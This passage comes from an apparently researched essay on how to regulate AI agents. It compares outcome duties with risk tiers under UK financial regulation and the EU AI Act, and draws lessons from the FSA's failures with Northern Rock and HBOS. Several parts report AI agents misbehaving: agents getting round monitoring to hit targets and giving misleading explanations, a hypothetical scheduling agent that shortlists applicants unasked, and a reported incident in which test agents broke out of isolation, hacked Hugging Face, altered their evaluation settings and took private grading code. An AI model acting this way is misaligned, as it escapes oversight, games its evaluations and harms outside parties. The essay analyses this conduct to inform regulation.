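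The duties in finance were less strict to begin with. The rulebook that Black examined in 2008 required the regulator to show that a firm was at fault in some way before punishing it for breaching a principle, and customers could not sue over such a breach. Reed and colleagues are probably right about where financial firms end up, but this results from the principles themselves as well as the guidance.

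Guidance can also make a duty more demanding. Black and colleagues reported in 2007 that most firms treated most of the Financial Services Authority's guidance as binding. Supervisors had begun to expect particular practices, such as "mystery shopping", in which testers pose as customers, though no rule required them. A firm that gets credit for following recommended steps has good reason to focus on them, so an outcome duty can gradually become a process duty without any change in its wording. British regulators have so far published only consultations and research on autonomous AI, so firms using agents have neither the protection nor the burdens of guidance.

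### Satisfied customers and suitable products

A firm under an outcome duty needs evidence of its results, but the easiest evidence to collect is often the wrong kind. During the Treating Customers Fairly initiative, many British financial firms proposed to use customer satisfaction surveys to show that they had sold suitable products. The regulator objected that customers could not judge complicated products for themselves and might be happy with an unsuitable one. *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages* (Gilad, 2012) quotes an official who said in 2006 that "satisfied consumers may have been treated very unfairly".

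A firm can sincerely try to comply with an outcome duty and still pursue a different outcome from the one the regulator wants. Gilad interviewed 61 people from banks, insurers and their advisers, and found that firms at first assumed they were already treating customers fairly. When the regulator pressed them, they treated the problem as one of producing evidence. They also interpreted fairness through a marketing idea they already used, "customer experience", which relies on surveys and feedback to increase satisfaction and loyalty. Some firms tied staff bonuses to satisfaction scores. Gilad chose the programme as an extreme case of ambiguous regulation, so the study does not show how firms respond to clearer duties.

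The regulator's review suggests that this was a common difficulty. The Financial Services Authority's *Treating customers fairly* (2008) reports on 96 of the larger firms, which had until March 2008 to find ways of measuring whether they treated customers fairly. Reviewers checked whether each firm's measures captured the relevant outcome, were accurate, and could be used by managers. Only 13% of the firms met the deadline. One of those that failed had "confused satisfaction with fairness", and Out-Law News, a legal news service, reported that many firms took great pride in their high satisfaction scores. Other firms that failed had counted outputs, such as how quickly they answered complaints, without checking whether the answers were fair.

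The same mistake would be easy to make with the office agent. The manager who asked for a ranking gets one in minutes and is pleased with it, but never meets the good candidate ranked near the bottom and so has no way to notice the error. The supplier could truthfully report that nearly all its customers were satisfied. To learn whether the rankings were any good, somebody would have to reassess a sample of rejected applications without seeing the agent's ranking.

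### Hitting the target

A regulator can avoid arguments about what counts as fair by setting a numerical target, but such targets encourage gaming. Christopher Hood's *Gaming in Targetworld* (2006) studies this in the targets that British governments set for hospitals and other public services. If officials base next year's target on this year's performance, managers have a reason to hold back, which Hood calls a ratchet effect. If everyone faces the same target, those who could easily exceed it have no reason to, which is a threshold effect. Organisations can also meet the target at the expense of whatever nobody measures, and Black cites Hood for the observation that they can "hit the target and miss the point". For example, some hospitals that had to deal with emergency patients within four hours kept them waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would start later.

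Suppose a regulator required the office agent to shortlist men and women at similar rates. An employer could comply by shortlisting more women and then rejecting them at interview. A later measure, such as who gets the job, would be harder to manipulate but slower to collect, and it would depend on many things besides the agent. Black thinks outputs are easier to game than outcomes, and that qualitative outcomes, such as acting fairly, are the hardest to game. Qualitative outcomes are also the hardest to measure. When the Financial Services Authority adopted its six goals for the treatment of customers, Black and colleagues noted that it was unclear how the regulator or firms would measure them.

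When a firm uses agents, the software itself may game the target. Reed and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, may encourage agents to get round monitoring and safeguards that stand between them and their goal. If an employer simply put the shortlisting target into the agent's instructions, the agent might meet it in a way that no one at the firm had intended or noticed. Responsive enforcement would then be harder, because the supervisor has to judge whether a firm is trying to comply.

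This is an argument for stating the duty in words and using numbers as evidence. The regulator would then investigate an unusual shortlisting rate, but a firm with a normal rate would still be in breach if it had discriminated in some other way.

### A good outcome for whom?

The Consumer Duty protects customers, but many of the people an agent affects are not customers of any firm involved. A rejected job applicant, for example, has bought nothing from the employer, the software supplier or the AI laboratory. A duty copied from Principle 12 would require the supplier to seek a good outcome for the employer but would not protect the applicant. This gap matters because an agent may put its user's aims ahead of everyone else's interests, as Reed and colleagues note.

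Extending the duty to everyone would not work either. If forty people apply for one job, thirty-nine will be disappointed however well the agent behaves. An agent that negotiates a lower rent for a tenant leaves the landlord worse off. The law therefore has to specify which results it forbids for people outside the relationship, such as losing an interview through unlawful discrimination or signing a contract because of a lie. Even then, a discrimination complaint is partly about how the agent ranked the applicants. Two equally qualified people may both fail to get an interview, but if one missed out because there were too few places and the other because the agent marked down a foreign surname, only the second has suffered discrimination.

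Where a duty would otherwise require an open-ended judgement about reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest the simpler test of whether the AI system performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. Courts could then ask experienced practitioners to assess what the system did, as they already ask doctors to assess other doctors' work. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar comparison for driving.

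Comparing an agent with human performance is less useful for recruitment than for driving, because crashes can be counted but there is no agreed measure of a good shortlist. Human recruiters also discriminate, so an agent that matched them might pass the test while breaking equality law. A biased agent used by many firms affects applicants to all of them, while a biased recruiter usually affects applicants to only one. Matching human performance is a reasonable minimum for the quality of an agent's work, but it cannot define the duties owed to people outside the firm, such as applicants.

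### Outcome duties in recent AI laws

Recent AI statutes contain little that resembles a strict outcome duty. Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, combines different kinds of duty. The duties to evaluate the model and report serious incidents are process duties, while the duty to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity is closer to a duty of care. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks comes closest to requiring a result, but it sets no level to which the risks must fall, so a disaster caused by a model would not by itself prove a breach. Providers can show that they comply by relying on an official code of practice, under which each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

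The Act's ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent comes closer to an outcome duty. But a provider with adequate safeguards has a defence, so liability here too depends partly on the care the provider took.

American states have mostly avoided outcome duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. In effect, each developer writes its own process duties and the state enforces them. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate effect on a group is not enough by itself to prove that intent. This is almost the opposite of an outcome duty, since an employer whose agent rejected qualified applicants because of their race would breach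 the ban only if someone had intended the discrimination.

California has also barred the defence that the Dutch tax authority tried. AB 316, a law passed in 2025, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including that the AI caused the harm.

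## What happens to each design when a system's uses change after release

Laws such as AB 316 matter most when an AI system does something that nobody bought it to do. Critics of risk tiers expect this to happen often with general-purpose agents, and they doubt that a tier chosen before release can cope with it. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. A system's tier follows from its intended purpose, which the provider settles before release.
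2. The provider of a general-purpose agent cannot settle what customers will use it for.
3. After release, new models, new tools and users' instructions change what the agent can do and what it actually does.
4. The law moves the agent to a higher tier too late, or not at all.
5. Many agents will therefore be in the wrong tier.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when a firm deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the firms involved have clearly separate roles. They accept that these assumptions may suit older kinds of AI and even generative AI, but think they do not hold for agents that act and adapt by themselves. They call the Act's approach "artifact-centric" because it regulates a particular model or system, while many of an agent's risks come from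 the setting where people use it.

### Who decides what a general agent is for

The claim that a system's tier depends on its purpose is the part of the argument least likely to be wrong. For nearly every entry in Annex III, the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose alone.

A provider cannot control how customers use its system, but it can settle the system's legal purpose by writing narrower documents, because the law goes by the provider's own documents. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues instead that the user defines the intended purpose of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, because the user chooses the specific use. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which mentions only the provider.

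The provider's main difficulty is that customers do not have to follow its documents. It could add technical restrictions, such as making the agent refuse to compare job applicants, but each one removes some of the generality that customers are paying for.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives two examples of how customers drift into sensitive uses. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one example, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. The human resources department still ranks candidates by hand, but some employees there use the assistant to summarise CVs, and others use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. In the other, university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and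 model answers, then mark the students' work themselves, using those answers. Neither organisation decided to deploy a high-risk system, and Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether either has.

These examples are invented, so they show a gap in the law but not how many organisations fall into it, which matters for the last step of the argument. If one customer in a thousand uses an office agent to assess applicants, the agent's tier accurately describes nearly all its use, but this does not make those applicants any safer.

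### What changes after release

The evidence that capabilities change is much stronger. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A supplier that replaced either of those two with Fable 5.2 might therefore almost double the share of such projects its product could complete, without changing the manual.

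The index measures agents' ability on freelance projects, which are not much like recruitment, and an able agent may not be put to new uses. But managers are more likely to delegate a job to software that does it well, so a large jump in ability makes new uses more likely even if nobody advertises them.

New tools can have a similar effect. Schnurr lists several changes that give a system new abilities without altering the underlying model, including connecting it to more data, adding software that lets it plan and act in steps, and revising its standing instructions. An office agent that had access only to calendars can assess applicants once someone connects it to the applications folder.

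An agent's behaviour can also vary while its use stays the same. Gardhouse and her co-authors describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending machine in the company's office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as its chief executive, it did substantially better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

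The vending machine case is good evidence that a test in one place may not predict what an agent will do in another, but it is weaker evidence against tiers. The agent's purpose was always to run a shop, so a tier based on purpose would have stayed correct. A tier has to identify which systems need precautions, which it can do even when nobody can predict how well a given system will perform. The case is more of a problem for the duties inside the high-risk tier, since they require the provider to test the system before sale.

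### When an update counts as a new system

The critics have to address EU law's mechanism for systems that change. If a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system, which must go through a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

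Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the original assessment did not cover these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, but they could still change who gets an interview. For example, the retailer might apply the system to all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one that predicts much more or less accurately.

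If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A provider can therefore reduce its later work by describing a broad range of changes in that assessment. This is reasonable if the provider has tested that range, but the rule also gives providers a reason to describe as many changes as an assessor will accept.

Many small updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them being substantial. Schnurr suggests that regulators might periodically review the series as a whole, though he notes that this would increase compliance costs. He would like official lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those the EU already has for software in medical devices.

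Another of his examples supports the criticism of regulating one artefact at a time. A hospital uses linked AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky an operation will be, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient afterwards. The first vendor updates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients, a change that the system's assessment allowed for. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something different from those its vendor tested it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has substantially modified either system. The Commission's approach of treating linked components as one system helps with classification, but the hospital cannot tell from it which vendor, if any, should have noticed the problem.

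The larger gap is that the rule on substantial modification applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Below that tier, there is no original conformity assessment to compare the changed system against. The supplier of an exempt scheduling agent can therefore give it a far more capable model without triggering the rule. A change to the agent has legal consequences only if it alters the agent's purpose.

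### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer or anyone else who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official copy of the text, marks the passages that legislators amended in July 2026.

In law, reclassification is immediate, because responsibility passes to the customer as soon as the system's purpose changes. In practice, the customer may not know that it has become responsible. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to oblige a customer who changes a system's purpose to tell the supplier, and a supplier that serves many customers over the internet may be unable to see what each is doing. An employer could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system and learn of it a year later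 from a rejected applicant's lawyer.

Article 25 fits even less well when the agent itself causes the change. Schnurr points out that an agent with access to an organisation's systems may start doing high-risk work as part of a broader task, even though nobody deployed it for that work. Applying the article requires identifying who modified the system's purpose, and in this case it may be that nobody did.

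The amendments help the customer in one respect. The original supplier already had to co-operate with the new provider, but Schnurr complained in June 2026 that the extent of this duty was unsettled. Under the amended text, the duty includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where needed. This directly addresses the complaint that one firm knows a model's faults while another knows how it is used.

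However, the supplier owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The customers most likely to become providers by accident are those whose supplier sold the agent for scheduling and ruled out all other uses. They would take on the heaviest duties in the Act with no right under this rule to the documents they need to meet those duties. Another part of Article 25 requires firms that supply models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what help they will give, and it contains no opt-out. Schnurr thought it unclear whether a supplier that had used the opt-out in the first rule would still owe help under the second, and the amended text does not resolve this.

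### The Commission's reply

The European Commission answers the critics by reading intended purpose broadly. Its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 put a generally marketed agent in the high-risk tier unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. This would apply particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The provider has to describe any limits clearly and concretely in all its materials, so a bare disclaimer is not enough.

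DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The presumption is limited because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its blog WSGR Data Advisor, the draft does not treat foreseeable misuse as part of the intended purpose. If a supplier has excluded recruitment throughout its materials, a customer who still uses the agent for recruitment is misusing it, even if that use was predictable.

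The guidelines are not yet final, and the Commission's page for them has only the drafts. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and has promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

If the final version keeps this test, the critics' argument is much weaker for agents sold for general office work. Such an agent will already be in the high-risk tier before any customer uses it to rank applicants, so reclassification cannot come too late. Fewer customers will also become providers by accident, because that part of Article 25 applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. The duties will stay with the supplier, which is usually better able to carry them out than an employer filling one vacancy.

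### Fewer missed systems, more harmless ones

The drawback is that the high-risk tier would cover many harmless uses. Suppose an AI agent for office work has a thousand business customers, and thirty of them use it to assess people. All thousand would be deployers of a high-risk system and have oversight duties, including the 970 that use it for meetings and expenses. The supplier would have to manage the risks of every listed use that its marketing did not exclude, which might range from marking exams to assessing creditworthiness.

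This weakens the main economic argument for tiers, that they confine expensive precautions to a minority of systems. The Commission's estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements dates from when it was drafting the Act, before general assistants were common. The estimate might still hold as a count of products, but a few general assistants may account for a large share of what people do with AI.

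For some agents, the effect could be close to a ban. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions and nobody can trace the changes. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the supplier of a broadly marketed agent like this would have to make the changes traceable, exclude the high-risk uses or stop selling it in the EU.

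Most suppliers would presumably exclude the uses, since that is cheapest. If they did so only on paper, the Commission's test would move many general agents back out of the high-risk tier while customers went on using them as before. The trade-off between missing risky systems and catching harmless ones therefore depends on how much proof of an exclusion a regulator demands. If consistent wording is enough, the law will miss many of the systems that critics worry about. If suppliers must also block the excluded uses technically, the law will miss fewer, but customers will lose functions that many of them use harmlessly.

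As a more practical starting point, Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inventory made before release would go out of date for the same reasons as a tier. But if the supplier or the employer kept it current, it would at least show when a calendar agent began opening job applications.

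### The same test for outcome duties

An outcome duty doesn't require a system to be reclassified when its use changes, but the duty usually covers only a particular relationship or industry. If a bank starts using its customer-service agent to choose between job applicants, Britain's Consumer Duty doesn't cover that use, and only equality and data protection law still apply. A change of use can therefore take an agent outside an outcome duty as well as outside its tier. This risk is greater when a regulator wrote the duty for one industry than when the duty is general, as in data protection.

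Reed and colleagues' objection about knowledge and control is more basic. Regulators normally assume that a firm can predict the risks of its business, guard against them, and explain what went wrong if those safeguards fail. An agent makes each of these harder. It chooses its own means, so its user may not foresee them. Its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect. If asked why it acted as it did, it will give a plausible explanation that may be unrelated to the real cause.

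The supply chain adds to the problem. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may not know about a risk built into its agent. Another firm may know about the risk and keep it confidential. The firm that created it may not have noticed. Or the risk may arise only when components from several firms work together, so that examining any one component would not reveal it. The amended Article 25 helps with the first, since it can oblige a supplier to disclose known failures, but a supplier can't disclose a risk it hasn't discovered. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same criticism of the Act and argue that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of fragmented responsibility.

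How damaging this is depends on what the law does to a firm that fails. It seems unfair to fine an employer for a fault it could neither see nor prevent. An order to stop using the agent, which requires no fault under the GDPR, is much less unfair, because the employer chose the agent and benefited from it. Firms are already responsible for their staff, whose minds they cannot read. Reed and colleagues reply that agents are less predictable than employees, partly because they imitate reasoning about cause and effect and may confuse correlation with causation. That is a good reason for an employer to give an agent fewer powers than a person, but a less convincing reason to reduce the employer's responsibility.

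They argue that responsibility based on human foresight and control may become increasingly unworkable, but that developers and integrators should still share responsibility according to what each contributed and could have prevented. The objection is therefore stronger against duties of reasonable care, which depend on foresight, than against strict duties.

Even a duty of reasonable care depends on what exactly a firm has to foresee. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. That may be right about a particular error, since no employer could foresee that an agent would mark people down for a certain style of CV. But employers can foresee that software which sorts applicants might sort them unfairly, and they can check the results for that without understanding how the software works.

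### The office agent starts ranking applicants

Suppose an employer licenses the office agent in 2028, once the high-risk rules apply, and the supplier has sold it only for scheduling. The human resources manager gradually expands its use. In the first month, the agent converts CVs into a single format. In the second, it makes a table of each applicant's degrees and years of experience. In the third, it adds a paragraph on each applicant's strengths, and in the fourth it ranks the applicants.

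Under the Commission's draft, converting files, sorting degrees into standard categories and presenting unaltered facts about someone's career are preparatory tasks, but producing a profile that affects who gets shortlisted is not. The agent's work therefore becomes high-risk at about the third month, when it starts to evaluate people.

It is much less clear whether the employer has changed the agent's purpose by then, since the manager has only typed some requests and the company has made no decision about them. If a few requests are enough, many employers will become providers without knowing it, which Schnurr thinks would defeat the aim of proportionate regulation. If they are not enough, the agent can rank applicants for as long as the manager likes and nobody has a provider's duties. Either way, applicants in the fourth month go without the precautions that somebody should have taken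 before the first month.

The agent could also start choosing between applicants without being asked. Suppose forty people have applied and the manager tells it to fill Thursday's six interview slots. The manager means the six applicants a colleague has already picked, but the agent cannot find that list, so it reads the applications and picks six itself. A scheduling agent given a scheduling task has then produced a shortlist, and it is hard to say that either the employer or the supplier has modified the agent's purpose.

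Under an outcome duty, the result is the same in all these cases. If the agent rejected people for an unlawful reason, the employer has breached its duty, regardless of who or what first decided to rank them. A standard of reasonable care would probably lead to the same result, since an employer that gives an agent forty applications and six slots can foresee that the agent might choose among them.

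The weakness of the outcome duty is that the employer may not know the scheduling agent has made a choice. Six people turn up for interviews on Thursday, and the manager assumes they are the right ones. The duty applied from the beginning, but it protects the other thirty-four applicants only if somebody compares the interview list with the applications. A duty to monitor, like the one in the Consumer Duty, would require that comparison. It would work better if the supplier also had to make the agent record that it had made a selection. The high-risk tier imposes this kind of logging duty, but it does not apply to a scheduling agent.

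### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI in November, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

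Tiers based on use are of almost no help here. OpenAI had not put a product on the market for breaking into other companies' computers. The high-risk duties were not in force, and no entry in Annex III describes what the agents did. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for "testing in real-world conditions". The agents did reach real computers at Hugging Face, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. It is unclear whether a test that spread beyond its laboratory meets that definition, so the exemption may still apply.

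The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models is more promising because it regulates models by capability. Schnurr reads one of the Act's recitals as excusing some purely internal uses of a company's own model, unless the model has systemic risk. A regulator might argue on this basis that the chapter covered agents running on such a model even though only OpenAI was using them. The company could reply that testing an unreleased model is exempt as development. The answer would depend on the model's status and very little on the agents' purpose.

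A duty to prevent one's AI systems from breaking into other people's computers would have applied whether or not the agents were for sale. The objection about knowledge and control is also much weaker here than it was for the employer. OpenAI made the agents, designed the test and ran it, so no other firm in a supply chain was withholding information it needed. OpenAI may not have foreseen a message board with 1,200 users, but a break-in is the kind of harm that isolation is meant to prevent when a company tests software's ability to hack.

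The duty would still have been broken only once the agents were inside Hugging Face. Preventing that would have required someone to check the isolation before the test began, so the rules would need either a process duty or a supervisor who asks for evidence in advance. An outcome duty owed to outsiders would also have missed part of what happened. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed the settings of their evaluation and retrieved private grading code. This harmed no outsiders, so it would not have breached the duty, but a regulator would want to know about it for much the same reasons it would want to know about the attack on Hugging Face.

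## Did principles-based supervision fail in Britain before 2008?

An outcome duty can prevent harm only if somebody checks on the firm before the harm happens. Sceptics doubt that regulators will do this, citing Britain, where the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised large banks by principles and those banks failed. They blame the principles and conclude that broad duties fail, so an AI regulator that relied on such duties would repeat the mistake.

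Some of Britain's largest banks failed, or survived only because the government rescued them. But the FSA also supervised HSBC and Standard Chartered, which fared much better in the crisis, as the FSA's chairman told MPs in evidence for the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009). It is also doubtful whether the FSA supervised the soundness of large banks by principles, and whether the principles caused the damage.

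### The FSA's case for principles

Black records four reasons the FSA gave in 2007 for relying more on its eleven principles and less on its thousands of pages of detailed rules. Detailed rules had not stopped misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public. Principles would last longer in a fast-changing market. Senior managers and small firms would find them easier to understand than a mass of requirements. Finally, a long rulebook encouraged firms to follow the letter of the rules and forget their purpose.

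Supporters of outcome duties for AI could give the same reasons today, but the FSA was mostly thinking about how firms treat their customers. Apart from the claim that principles last longer, its reasons have little to do with whether a bank can survive heavy losses, which was the problem in 2007 and 2008.

Under the new approach, the FSA cut its own rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on an industry group's guidance instead, although Black notes that the deleted rules had mostly repeated other texts. It also began to "confirm" guidance that trade bodies had written. A firm could cite its compliance with confirmed guidance in its defence, and the FSA promised not to hold departures from that guidance against firms.

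The FSA also became more willing to enforce the principles on their own. Its first leaders had reassured firms that it would not punish a breach of a principle alone. But in 2006–7, 30% of its enforcement cases rested only on principles, and a year later 44% did. We cannot tell from Black's percentages how many cases there were or how many involved large banks. The percentages are good evidence that a regulator can enforce broad duties, but not that the FSA used those duties to challenge how banks lent money.

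### Close supervision of sales but not of solvency

The FSA did supervise firms closely by principle in one area. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme rested almost entirely on Principle 6, which the FSA had worded so that "customers" meant only retail customers. Firms had to show they were achieving six outcomes at every stage, from designing a product and paying the sales staff to dealing with customers after the sale. Many struggled to find the right evidence, but Black considers the programme "very far from light touch".

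This way of working never spread to prudential supervision. The staff who supervised the soundness of large banks mainly checked structures, processes and reporting lines, and treated business strategy as a matter for management. The FSA's risk assessment system also made little use of the principles, because separate staff had built it around the FSA's statutory objectives. Supervisors generally turned to the principles only when considering enforcement. Large banks therefore had principles in their rulebook without the kind of supervision that makes principles work. Black suggests that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was not principles-based enough.

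That may be too favourable to principles. Treating Customers Fairly took up supervisors' time, and at HBOS, one of the banks that failed, supervisors gave it priority over checking the bank's financial soundness. The FSA would have needed many more people to supervise lending as closely as sales. Not everyone thought the close supervision of sales had worked, either. In 2010 a new government criticised the FSA for concentrating too little on retail regulation.

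### Northern Rock and the lightest regime

Northern Rock was the first large British bank to fail in the financial crisis. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) describes how it grew over ten years into the country's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with assets of more than £100 billion, by making competitively priced mortgages easy to get. Savers' deposits could not fund that growth, so the bank depended on wholesale funding, which is large loans from other financial institutions and investors. When this funding became unavailable in the summer of 2007, Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for emergency loans, and its customers rushed to withdraw their savings. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

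The House of Commons Treasury Committee's January 2008 report, *The run on the Rock*, put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors and their "reckless business model". It also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

The FSA's principles had little to do with that failure. The FSA sorted firms by the risk they posed to its objectives and gave the riskier ones more attention. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), an FSA panel decided about eighteen months before the run that Northern Rock merited the lightest regime, and lengthened the gap between its main reviews from two years to three. The FSA's internal auditors later found that it had not required its supervisors to analyse the bank's finances, and that they had provided no analysis.

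Between the main reviews, supervisors should have kept a "close and continuous" watch on the bank. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), a newspaper report on the internal audit, counts only eight "close and continuous" meetings between the start of 2005 and August 2007, with none in 2005. Black describes the monitoring as remote and ad hoc, and adds that the rest of the FSA assumed there was far more of it.

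Accounts differ on how the FSA had rated Northern Rock's impact, meaning the damage its failure would do. Black writes that the FSA ranked the bank as relatively low impact, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) and Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* both describe it as a "high impact" firm. The official rating was probably high impact, since Moore reports that Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm for which the FSA had no programme of actions to reduce its risks. If so, the FSA knew how much damage the bank's failure could do and still put the bank under the lightest regime. Only three FSA staff worked on it permanently. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted to MPs that a three-year gap between reviews was inadequate.

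The FSA's supervision of Northern Rock was therefore partly a failure of risk tiering, which sceptics of broad duties usually propose as the safer design. The FSA based how often it reviewed the bank on the risk category it had assigned, so supervisors had little chance of discovering that the category was wrong.

The FSA's tiers determined how much supervision a firm received, whereas the AI Act's determine what duties apply. But an AI authority with few staff will probably use the Act's tiers to allocate supervision too, and spend little time on suppliers outside the high-risk tier. Three years between reviews would be far too long for AI agents, given how quickly their abilities change.

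Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that Sants called this "impossible to judge". Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman later in 2008, quoted a colleague's view that even perfect supervision of the bank under the existing system would have made almost no difference to the wider crisis. Both men led the organisation at fault, which gave them some motive to doubt that better supervision would have helped. The claim about the wider crisis is still plausible, because other banks relied on the same markets.

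### What supervisors did not ask HBOS

HBOS is harder for defenders of the FSA to explain, because its supervisors had noticed most of the dangers. Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged to form HBOS in 2001. It became Britain's largest mortgage lender and one of its two largest commercial property lenders. On 1 October 2008 it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency loans. By the end of 2011 it had recorded losses of £52.6 billion on its loans and securities.

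In *The failure of HBOS plc (HBOS)* (2015), the FSA's successors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), hold the bank's board ultimately responsible for its failure. But they also find that the FSA trusted the managers of large banks too much and did too little to test what they said. The FSA avoided criticising a bank's business model in case it seemed to be acting as a "shadow director". John Tiner, the FSA's chief executive until 2007, told the review that the FSA should check that a bank's board was judging individual loans, not judge them itself.

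In the years before the crisis, supervisors raised concerns with HBOS's managers about the bank's concentration in commercial property, its dependence on wholesale funding, and controls that had not kept up with its growth. They usually accepted the managers' answers. When the bank presented its business plan for 2006 to 2010, for example, it assured supervisors that its corporate lending division "won't be chasing deals", but the division's loans grew by 22% in 2007.

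A stress test in 2005 was the supervisors' best chance to find out more. The FSA told HBOS to estimate its losses on commercial property in several bad scenarios, including a long recession like Japan's. The bank complained that this was "over the top". Supervisors rejected its first results as inadequate, so it hired outside forecasters and tried again. The final version included a catastrophic scenario that would cost £10.2 billion, and the bank put its probability at less than one in 100,000. Some calculations used averages for the whole portfolio and took little account of where loans were concentrated. The supervisors did not verify the work, and in July 2006 they told the bank they were satisfied.

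Between 2008 and 2011 the bank's corporate division lost £21.9 billion, mostly on commercial property. The supervisors can't fairly be blamed for not predicting this, and the FCA and PRA doubt that any scenario that seemed plausible at the time would have predicted it. But the supervisors could have checked the bank's assumptions, although the FSA had never trained them to review a stress test.

In spring 2008 the supervisors asked to see some of the bank's loan files. They found that the bank's analysis was much poorer than they had expected, and that it had lent more money to a client who would otherwise have defaulted. FSA specialists then reviewed the corporate loans and reported several serious weaknesses in July, less than three months before the bank failed. The supervisors could have obtained the files years earlier just by asking for them.

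Detailed rules were one reason the FSA had not examined HBOS's lending more closely. Its credit risk specialists were almost fully occupied with Basel II, the new international rules on bank capital, which allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The supervisors assumed that checking HBOS's models would also reveal any problems with its lending. In an April 2008 assessment of the bank, the FSA admitted that it had relied on the Basel work instead of separately reviewing how HBOS managed credit risk.

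Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have exposed the problem either. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that HBOS had ever breached its capital requirements, and in June 2007 its capital was well above the minimum. The rules on liquidity (a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time) were so weak that HBOS had set itself a much stricter standard. At the Bank of England's *HBOS Report Press Conference* (2015), officials blamed both these inadequate international standards and the light-touch approach for leaving supervisors without the tools they needed.

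### Did the principles do the damage?

Lord Turner said that the FSA had supervised Northern Rock badly, but that its supervision of HBOS was "a competent execution" of a mistaken philosophy. Later evidence does not support the word "competent". The team responsible for HBOS had three changes of manager in under four years, lacked experience and got little help from senior staff. But the FCA and PRA agree with Turner that the FSA's general approach was the main problem.

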